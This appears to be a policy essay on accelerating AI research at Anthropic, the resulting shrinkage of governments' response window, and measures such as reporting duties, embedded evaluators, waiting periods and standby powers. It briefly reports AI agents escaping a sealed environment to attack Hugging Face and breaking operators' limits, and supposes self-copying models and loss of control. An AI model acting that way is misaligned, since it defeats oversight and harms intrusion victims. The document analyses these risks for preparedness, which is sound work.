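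Outsiders would have missed some of the acceleration. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend.

METR listed several ways it could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look fast by comparison. But some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the index had sometimes understated real-world effects.

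Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by arguing that revealing what drives the acceleration would help other companies go faster too. He may be right, but the redactions also prevent legislators from testing the claim they would be acting on.

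Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models. Its independence is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it can't replace the missing data. The people who worked on the study disagreed among themselves, but most came to believe that the pace had about doubled.

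Even with full access, experts can disagree about whether a company has crossed its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the study, thinks Anthropic has also crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which the company had only said it might soon meet. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below two, and its interval extends well to both sides, so the figures are consistent with either view.

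### Weak and strong recursion

Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works for OpenAI but was giving his own views, published one of the more careful sceptical replies. He distinguishes weak recursion, where a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, from strong recursion, where the technology plans and builds its successor alone. Weak recursion is common. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the rails for new lines. He accepts METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost none of strong recursion, since people at Anthropic probably still define most of the "well-specified" tasks.

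METR's findings partly support him. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that AI working entirely alone would soon contribute more. But in the model, acceleration depends on how much faster research goes when the software improves. If people kept choosing every project while AI made each one quicker, progress would still accelerate until the people became the bottleneck.

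Hyperdimensional makes a stronger point about computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but AI assistants also need computing power to run, and companies have expanded that enormously. If the acceleration comes mostly from running many more assistants, Anthropic can sustain it only by continuing to buy more chips. Money and chip production would then limit the acceleration, and outsiders could see it more easily because data centres are hard to hide.

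### Are ideas getting harder to find too quickly?

Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, reduces the dispute to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In the model, r is below 1 if they do and above 1 if AI improves faster.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. According to Noahpinion's summary, he argued that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. He also argued that each gain in AI's abilities should speed up research less than the last, and that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money. He saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

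METR's study weakens Naam's last point, at least for one company. Naam wrote before the study came out, and the models that showed the acceleration were not public. His first point still fits the evidence, since in August Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's work, always under supervision, but it is unclear how long that will last.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit has taken more resources than the last. That alone doesn't show that the feedback is too weak for an explosion, because at r = 2 each doubling also takes more research than the one before. They provide stronger evidence by estimating an economic model of self-improvement, from which they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, making an explosion less likely. However, the data for any such estimate come mostly from years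 when people did nearly all the research and companies were rapidly adding chips. This makes it hard to separate the effects of research from those of chips, or to know what will happen when AI does more of the research.

METR's economists have also studied this problem. In July 2026 METR published a summary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In August Cunningham and Nate Rush checked whether public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms had begun to grow faster. These records don't depend on what AI companies choose to disclose, but they omit progress that stays inside the companies.

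The team that studied Anthropic had also expected diminishing returns to prevent a large acceleration, because progress had depended so heavily on adding computing power. Most of its members changed their minds after seeing the internal data. They found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, so they weren't confident in that conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

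The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more confident. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. He argues that in both fields AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. Noahpinion quotes his estimate that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a human one, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. The arithmetic is about right, since a week has 168 hours and most people work around 40. But testing an idea in AI research usually requires a training run, which checking a proof does not.

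There is now fairly good evidence of a faster pace for one company and one kind of task, but only weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. The estimates rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9, but they include different models, and their uncertainty is larger than the gaps between them. A single jump to twice the old pace would fit them as well as a continuing rise.

### Three paths for the response window

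Suppose a government would have had 12 months to respond to a change in AI at the pace of progress before October 2025. The table shows how long the same amount of progress would take on three hypothetical paths. In the first, progress returns to the old pace. In the second, it stays at twice the old pace. In the third, it starts at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles every year.

| When the first sign appears | Old pace returns | Twice the old pace | Pace doubles every year |
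|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| In one year | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| In two years | 12 months | 6 months | 1.4 months |

If Naam or Garicano and Imas are right, the window should stay near the values in the first or second column. A government with nothing prepared would still be too late, because its lag in the first section's example was 20 months. But one with a law in force, an automatic trigger and an agency ready to act needed only 6 months, so it would be just in time at twice the old pace. If the acceleration depends on buying chips, the government could also watch data centre construction for advance warning.

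On the third path, even the best-prepared government in that example would be too late almost from the start. This path is milder than the one Cotra considers possible. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, it would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive. Any of the bottlenecks could make it wrong, but if it were right, only measures already in force when the acceleration began would have much effect.

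Some effects of AI would speed up more than others. A model newly able to break into computers can do harm on the day a company first runs it, as OpenAI's agents showed in July. Employers would still take time to reorganise their offices, so the time to respond to a surge in unemployment would probably shrink by less than the table suggests.

A government also needs to know which path it is on, and at present it depends on the companies to find out. Anthropic chose to invite METR to investigate, and 85 days passed between the start of the work and publication. That is about twice as long as the window in the bottom right corner of the table.

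## What could governments do about self-improving AI before it speeds up?

A government that waits for an obvious acceleration before it starts writing a law could finish too late to respond. Chan, Winter and colleagues described a year's advances taking weeks in their September 2026 white paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to slow or steer it, and prepare society for the results. Some of them work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, so they know the research firsthand but also have a stake in the rules.

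### How soon would a government know?

AI companies use their newest models internally first, so research could speed up for months before the effects appeared in any product. Chan and colleagues suggest making companies report standard figures to governments and independent auditors. The share of research done by AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient would help them tell whether research had begun to accelerate. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI assistants. Economists need that breakdown to estimate r, which determines whether progress speeds up or fades in the last section's model.

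Existing laws don't provide this. According to the paper, they either don't properly cover the AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify which figures to report.

Governments could set up a reporting duty fairly quickly once a legislature has agreed to it. Anthropic already publishes one such figure, the share of its research that Claude leads, and California's AI safety law took effect three months after the governor signed it. Officials would first have to define the figures so that companies couldn't each choose a flattering method, and that might take another six months.

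Infrequent reporting by companies can use up most of the time a government has to respond. Suppose a government would have 12 months at the old pace of progress, but on the first day of a quarter the pace starts to rise smoothly, doubling by the end of that quarter and again in each later one. Twelve months of progress at the old pace now takes about 5.7 months. If companies report every quarter and take six weeks to compile the figures, about as long as large American companies get for their quarterly accounts, the government first sees the change after 4.5 months, when 78% of its time to respond has gone.

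| How the government finds out | Months until it knows | Share of the window gone | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report, compiled in six weeks | 4.5 | 78% | 1.2 |
| Monthly report, compiled in two weeks | 1.5 | 26% | 4.2 |
| Expert inside the company, who needs a month to be sure | 1 | 17% | 4.7 |

In the first section's example, an agency with a law already in force needed two months to act. Quarterly reports would leave it too little time, but either of the other options would leave enough. If the pace doubled only once and then held steady, the window would last 6.8 months, and even quarterly reports would leave the agency just enough time.

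A badly chosen trigger could waste the time available. The average pace over the first quarter is only 1.44 times the old one, so a rule that required twice the old pace wouldn't fire until the second report, after 7.5 months, when the window would already have closed. Monthly figures would come sooner, but progress in the first month is only about 12% faster than before, which officials could easily mistake for noise. Even with a year of data, METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.5 to 2.8.

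A doubling every quarter is an extreme assumption, but it has some basis in the central estimates of Chan and colleagues. These imply that, once AI did all the research, the pace would double in about nine months, then in about five, and then in less than three. They stress that the estimates rest on limited data and don't account for shortages of computing power. If the estimates are roughly right, quarterly reports would be frequent enough at first but too infrequent about a year later.

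### Evaluators inside the companies

An expert inside the company could also ask why a figure had changed. Chan and colleagues compare these embedded auditors to the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants and to the officials who supervise American banks.

Anthropic made a similar commitment on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay called for giving evaluators access like an employee's, having governments and industry in democratic countries manage the pace of AI, and coordinating with China. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, says that evaluators have begun work with Anthropic, so the arrangement took at most 79 days to start.

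A public inspectorate would take much longer to set up, because it needs a law, secure ways to handle company secrets, and staff who understand the research. Such people could earn far more at the companies they inspect. The EU allowed two years between the AI Act's entry into force and enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models. A government that needed to act faster could give legal powers to evaluators already inside the companies.

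Those powers matter because access alone doesn't get information to a government, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions, said in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat that the METR study was separate from the embedded evaluators but showed why they were a good idea. A law could let evaluators give their full findings to a few cleared officials while the public gets the redacted version. The law should also stop a company from dismissing evaluators for what they find, since a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants.

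### The companies' own thresholds

Some developers have promised to act when AI reaches a stated level. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now says it wouldn't stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as capable, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

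Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, which makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. Anthropic's explanation is a good argument for legislation, because a rule that applied to every developer would remove the competitive reason for abandoning it.

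The new policy relies on published goals and on risk reports every three to six months, and thezvi advises reading it as a plan rather than a set of commitments. A plan can still produce results. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Its deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on 6 October. But the risk reports would come no more often than the quarterly ones in the example, and possibly only half as often.

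The policy's threshold for faster research, a doubling of the old pace, got its first real test on 10 November, when Anthropic told investors it had reached it. The company had said earlier that it might do so soon. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

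Counting expectations is sensible, because test scores show faster research only after it has happened. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously recognised an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check its forecast, because Anthropic didn't say in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and Zinner found no separate announcement.

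Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to slow down. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and do more research on security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. A company can therefore slow down without having pledged to, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so.

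OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set a higher threshold. A model could reach the framework's top level for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Three months at that pace would equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. A government that waited for OpenAI to confirm that a model had reached this level would probably act too late.

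### Ways to slow the loop

Governments could require companies to put safety measures in place before continuing, or limit how much a model's capabilities may rise in a given period. Chan and colleagues list both options, and also suggest requiring some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection and working out with data centre operators how to pause particular research jobs. Outsiders would need to test the isolation regularly, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal.

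Under a more specific proposal in Amodei's second essay, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Governments could also block models that failed independent safety tests.

A waiting period would have the most effect when progress was fastest. Suppose four successive models take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months to build, because each speeds up work on the next. The fourth is ready after about 11 months, or about 20 if every model has to wait three months before it can help. The wait also keeps models at least three months apart, which is longer than the two months a prepared agency needs. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a 90-day wait would probably have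 kept the July model out of most of the work on the other two.

The example assumes that research stops during the wait, but people and older models would keep working, so the delay would be shorter. A company could also keep improving an existing model in small steps and claim that it never had a new one. The law would have to define what counts as new, perhaps by a rise in test scores, and evaluators would have to check whether a model met that definition.

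A direct limit on capability growth would be harder to enforce because nobody has a precise enough measure. If a law limited companies to twice the old pace of progress and the best estimate was as uncertain as METR's, a company could argue in court that it had complied. Better tests would probably take a year or more to develop, and AI systems would keep becoming too capable for them to measure.

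Requiring human approval would be simpler. An article in the National Law Review proposes that companies document a person's approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. A named senior employee would be responsible for what the model does and have the authority to pause it, much as financial firms name people to supervise their trading algorithms. Companies could start within months, because the rule needs no new technology. But approval does little good if the person doesn't understand the work, and Anthropic has warned investors that it may lose sight of some of its own processes as AI takes over more of them.

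All these powers could be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Giving the decision to an independent agency with published criteria would reduce that risk, though setting up the agency would take more time. Slowing AI progress might also delay new medical treatments.

### What should a law forbid?

Some members of Congress want to pause AI self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a bill that would impose criminal penalties and ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

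Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill in September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would stop companies from training or modifying any AI system built with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

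The pause has a big advantage over the other measures because AI development would wait for the government. If the department took two years to set up, AI companies would lose two years, but the response window would hardly shrink. But a president or Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely by never finishing the hiring. Read literally, the ban on modifying systems would also prevent a developer from retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault.

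The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, wants limits on self-improving AI without waiting for a new government department. Its policy director, Brakel (2026), says in *We must pressure AI companies* that countries should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers work out how to make it safe. He welcomes on-site inspectors but insists that governments must not give companies protection from lawsuits in return.

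Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, objects to banning weak recursion, where AI helps people build better AI. He points out that safety research depends on it, because companies use AI to monitor other AI systems, strengthen their security and study how models work. A broad ban could make AI less safe. But he supports laws to prevent strong recursion, where AI would build better AI without real human control. He also supports embedded evaluators, audits and public reports of worrying incidents.

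AI companies would lose very little now from a ban on strong recursion. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has told investors it doesn't currently expect to be able to safely use Claude to design and build new models without meaningful human oversight. The ban would probably be easiest to pass now, before any company depends on strong recursion.

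It wouldn't solve the problem of speed, though. Ball accepts that weak recursion could make AI advance faster over the next year than it ever has, and raise the risks from the most capable systems. A waiting period deals with this better than a ban on full autonomy, while still letting companies use existing AI in their research.

Amodei's position is between Ball's and the Future of Life Institute's. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement and slow the pace, but he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His company also has a strong interest in where the limit falls. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is central to its business plan and that any slowdown beyond the evaluators must apply to the whole industry. Casar responded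 to Amodei's second essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts.

The White House opposes slowing AI development. President Trump sees AI as essential to global competition and the American stock market, according to the Associated Press, and has encouraged "self-policing". In September he signed a voluntary AI safety accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release a model.

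The competition argument is strongest against a pause that binds only American companies, because Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. It is much weaker against reporting or evaluators, which would barely slow anyone down. A government that wanted to stay ahead would also benefit from knowing how fast its own companies were moving.

### Agreements that countries can check

The United States and China would find it easier to slow down together if each could verify that the other had done so. Inspectors would need to tell whether a data centre was training a new model, running AI research assistants or serving ordinary customers, without learning its owner's secrets. Methods for doing this are still mostly at the research stage. If they required new chips, they would probably take several years to put in place, because chips take years to design and companies would keep using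 the old ones in the meantime.

Brakel therefore wants governments to develop the tools before any treaty exists, as do Chan and colleagues. The tools are useful only if they are ready in time, and building them does not commit anyone to a slowdown.

Diplomacy has started with smaller steps. After the Chinese president's state visit in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. The channel could help each country learn of accidents in the other sooner, but it doesn't limit what either may build. Later that month, several heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel says this was the first time heads of state had recognised that companies can't manage the risks alone, and that world leaders have called for an international governance institution. Creating one would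 take years unless governments gave the job to an existing body.

Governments also need to reduce the risk of war. A country that expected a rival's AI to give it a decisive military lead might attack first. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries make clear whether and how they would try to deter a rival from greatly expanding automated AI research, and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. A war game takes months at most to organise and could show officials which powers they lack while there is still time to ask for them.

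### Preparing everyone else

In case an acceleration happens anyway, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and a loss of control over AI. A small team could write a first version in a few months, as the two Treasury officials did before the financial crisis of 2008. Putting the plans into practice would take longer. For instance, the plan for job losses would fail if states still couldn't change their benefit payments quickly.

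Officials could also use AI to draft rules and analyse reports faster. This would shorten the policy lag, though mainly the part spent on paperwork. A legislature would still have to vote, and somebody would have to check the AI's work, especially its assessments of AI companies.

Governments should start with the measures that depend on physical work. Chan and colleagues expect that AI may speed up attack and defence by similar amounts in cybersecurity, because both are mostly digital. Biology is different because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Vaccine factories and stocks of protective equipment take years to build up, and they would also be useful in a natural pandemic.

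Safeguards against the misuse of AI by governments may be just as slow. Leaders who want to break the law currently need many officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI that replaced those officials might obey, unless its developers had trained it not to. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to follow the law, giving the other branches of government their own AI tools, and making sure citizens' groups have AI good enough to detect abuses. A legislature could put the requirement to follow the law into purchasing rules now, while agencies still employ the people the systems might replace.

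## How is policy prepared for events nobody can date?

Governments often prepare by ranking risks and planning for the ones they consider most likely or most harmful. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call this "predict-then-act" and argue that it works badly for AI. Britain's national risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or seem less likely than once in 100,000 years. Such a list can easily omit an event nobody can date.

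Even a good prediction can be too narrow. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19.

Several other methods don't require a date. They help with different parts of the policy lag.

| Method | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Capability-based planning | Reveals gaps in noticing, deciding and carrying out, but doesn't close them |
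| Emergency plans and exercises | Shorten deciding and carrying out |
| If-then commitments | Shorten noticing and deciding |
| Drafted laws and standby powers | Shorten deciding |
| Review and expiry clauses | Shorten the time a bad measure stays in force |
| Soft law | Shortens deciding, because it needs no vote |
| Standing experts | Shorten noticing and the technical part of deciding |
| Reversible decisions | Lengthen the response window |

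### Planning around what a government must be able to do

Capability-based planning means asking what a government must be able to do across many scenarios, instead of predicting which one will happen. Planners gather scenarios, list the responses each one requires, find the responses that many scenarios share, and test whether the government can carry them out. Defence and emergency planners already work this way, but Mengesha and colleagues say nobody has seriously applied the method to AI.

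They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, a seizure of power with AI's help, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid collecting only the scenarios they expected, they divided each kind using three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers.

They then described each capability as an action and its target, such as cutting off a model's computing power. For every scenario, they asked whether the government would need the capability, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored how much each capability would help and how much damage using it would do.

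The results are only illustrative because the team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of its 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. A full version with 28 scenarios would have 1,820 pairs of capabilities and scenarios to judge. The pilot ratings suggest that a competent government would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities beforehand, and that existing institutions could improvise more of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks than to a loss of control.

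Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities, so a government could start on both before agreeing how much risk to accept. But when the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing models already in use, the highest share of any capability.

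Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be only about 28% (0.9¹²). Fixing one gap would barely help if several others remained.

### An example with three scenarios

The table applies the method to three scenarios: sudden job losses, a cyberattack by AI agents, and a developer that reports runaway research progress. The last column is a rough judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections.

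| The government must be able to | Job losses | Cyberattack | Runaway research | Position in the US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get prompt data from AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly voluntary at federal level |
| Check the data with its own experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some experts, limited access |
| Put one agency in charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Least clear for runaway research |
| Order a company to stop running a model | No | Yes | Yes | No federal law written for this |
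| Coordinate with other countries | No | Yes | Yes | First steps, such as the channel with China |
| Pay millions of people quickly | Yes | No | No | Weak in many states |
| Repair damaged computer systems | No | Yes | No | Established, but not tested at this scale |

The first three capabilities appear in every scenario and are fairly cheap. A government that had them would be better prepared even if it had misjudged which scenario was most likely.

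Mengesha and colleagues suggest checking separately for capabilities that have no substitute, because counting scenarios can undervalue them. Fast payments, for example, appear only once, but nothing else on the list can replace them if millions of people lose their jobs.

The choice of scenarios also affects the answer. If three more cyberattacks were added to the list, repairing computers would go from being needed in one scenario out of three to four out of six, although the real risks would be the same. Something like this happened in the United States, where 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of capabilities were about terrorism. Officials chose the scenarios in the mid-2000s, and they still shaped the list long after the threats had changed.

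A plan can also fail because nobody pays for it. Capability-based planning makes this fairly likely, since it produces a long list of gaps but no rule for when to fund them. Mengesha and colleagues admit that their method has no triggers. They also found no body in Britain responsible for working out which AI capabilities the government needs across departments.

### Planning for AI emergencies

Emergency preparedness covers fewer scenarios in more detail. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US federal government would handle three: a company losing control of an AI that speeds up AI research, a foreign power stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and people using a freely available model to develop biological weapons.

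They divided the government's task into detection, escalation and response, and found gaps in each. A company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test might not have to report it. An official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who didn't see why faster AI research was a security problem. Officials had only recently begun to consider many of the scenarios.

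In the study's first scenario, the government has 48 hours to stop development, secure the model weights and assemble the right experts. The study's ten recommendations include regular interviews with company staff, inspectors inside the companies, a hotline with trained staff, written plans, drills and a dedicated emergency office. Such a hotline could have helped Australia, where OpenAI's warning about the Medicare intrusion went to a public mailbox.

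Some circumstances have changed since 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order by President Joe Biden that had created the reporting duties the study aimed to strengthen. Inspectors have started work at Anthropic, but only because the company invited them. The study's scenario of an AI escaping from a company's secure computers is also less hypothetical since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

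The government has since written guidance for this kind of incident, in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits without instructions to do so. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency and CISA protects civilian networks. The practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting and stopping it, checking the safeguards before restarting, and notifying the government. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of the problem in these incidents, rather than the target as in ordinary cybersecurity.

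The document came out on 16 October, 95 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, but work on it had started earlier. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces it to a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI plan and a NIST workshop in May 2026. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. This is a serious weakness if companies can choose whether to follow the advice on contacting victims. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA added guidance in December on containing intrusions by AI agents faster.

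### Commitments that start at a threshold

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified precaution if a specified capability appears, so it doesn't require a forecast of when that will happen. AI companies have adopted such commitments, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that Holden Karnofsky first proposed them with governments in mind too. A government could commit to inspecting every developer or activating a standby power once tests showed a certain ability.

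The threshold has to come well before the danger, because tests and precautions take time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours. Officials test models every three months, and the precaution takes six months to put in place, so up to nine months could pass after a model crosses the threshold. The threshold should therefore be 40 hours divided by 2 to the power of (9 ÷ doubling time):

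- if the horizon doubles every seven months, about 16 hours;
- if it doubles every four months, about 8 hours.

A threshold that was safe at the old rate of progress would be far too high at the new one. A lower threshold gives more time, but it imposes costs on developers whose models may never become dangerous. Governments could reduce these costs by requiring more frequent tests at the first threshold and expensive precautions only at a second, higher one.

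The typical failure is a threshold that nobody can measure. In this example, the danger level is already above 16 hours, the most that METR's tests can reliably measure. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. A government would need its own tests and a rule for what to do when the results were unclear. Otherwise a company could cite the uncertainty as a reason to carry on.

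### Laws and powers written in advance

British officials had drafted a law for an influenza pandemic before 2020. They adapted it for Covid-19, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after the government introduced it.

Whoever drafts a law gains influence over its final form. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately preparing for the public reaction to an AI catastrophe. They see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to shape the laws that leaders would turn to afterwards. A legislature with no draft of its own could end up using theirs. The companies have valuable technical knowledge, so legislators should hear from them, but preferably before a crisis, when there is time to check what they say.

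A standby power goes further in that it is already law, but it stays unused until somebody declares that a stated event has happened. Unemployment triggers work this way, with a statistic as the test. For AI, a standby power might let an official order a developer to stop running a particular system. Mengesha and colleagues use the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Stopping it would require legal authority over both the developer and the company renting out the computers.

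Standby powers are open to abuse, especially if the person who declares the emergency also gains the power. In February 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused him most of the money. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution. The 1976 National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision effectively removed that option. Emergencies can also become routine. The one President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

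Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, though the government can make new ones. A power to stop an AI system could work in a similar way. An independent evaluator would first have to confirm the danger, the order would cover one system for 14 days, and only a vote could extend it. The evaluator's check would add some delay, so the law might allow a 48-hour order without it.

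### When should the law end?

A review clause requires officials to reconsider a law by a certain date. An expiry clause ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Both are useful when lawmakers have to act before they understand a technology, because they make mistakes easier to correct. They may also make the law easier to pass, since doubters know it won't last forever.

Expiry clauses often achieve less than intended. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act an expiry date, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Laws that still have broad support can also lapse. A law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks had support in both parties, yet it expired at the end of September 2025, just before a budget dispute shut down much of the federal government. Congress restored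 it only in November.

Fixed review dates also work poorly when technology advances unevenly. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow by a factor of 64 (2⁶) between reviews two years apart. If progress stopped, the same review might have nothing new to consider. Mengesha and colleagues recommend updating plans when conditions reach agreed signposts. A law could combine the two by requiring a review every two years or when a signpost is reached, whichever comes first. The expiry date would still have to be fixed, so that a government couldn't extend a power by claiming that no signpost had been reached.

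### Rules without legal force

Soft law means standards, guidelines and codes of conduct that courts can't enforce directly. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), the law professor Gary Marchant recommends it as the best available response to that problem because it is easier to change, can cross borders and lets people abandon what doesn't work. Governments often issue soft law themselves, as the three US agencies did in October. In May, CISA and other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on the careful use of AI agents (CISA, 2026). A treaty among the five countries would probably have taken years to negotiate.

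Companies can ignore soft law. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that the programmes did what they promised.

He found that the better programmes were enforced indirectly and were seen as legitimate. Leading journals, for instance, won't publish stem cell research unless the scientists followed agreed standards. Insurers could similarly refuse to cover an AI company that ignored safety guidelines, and courts could treat the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

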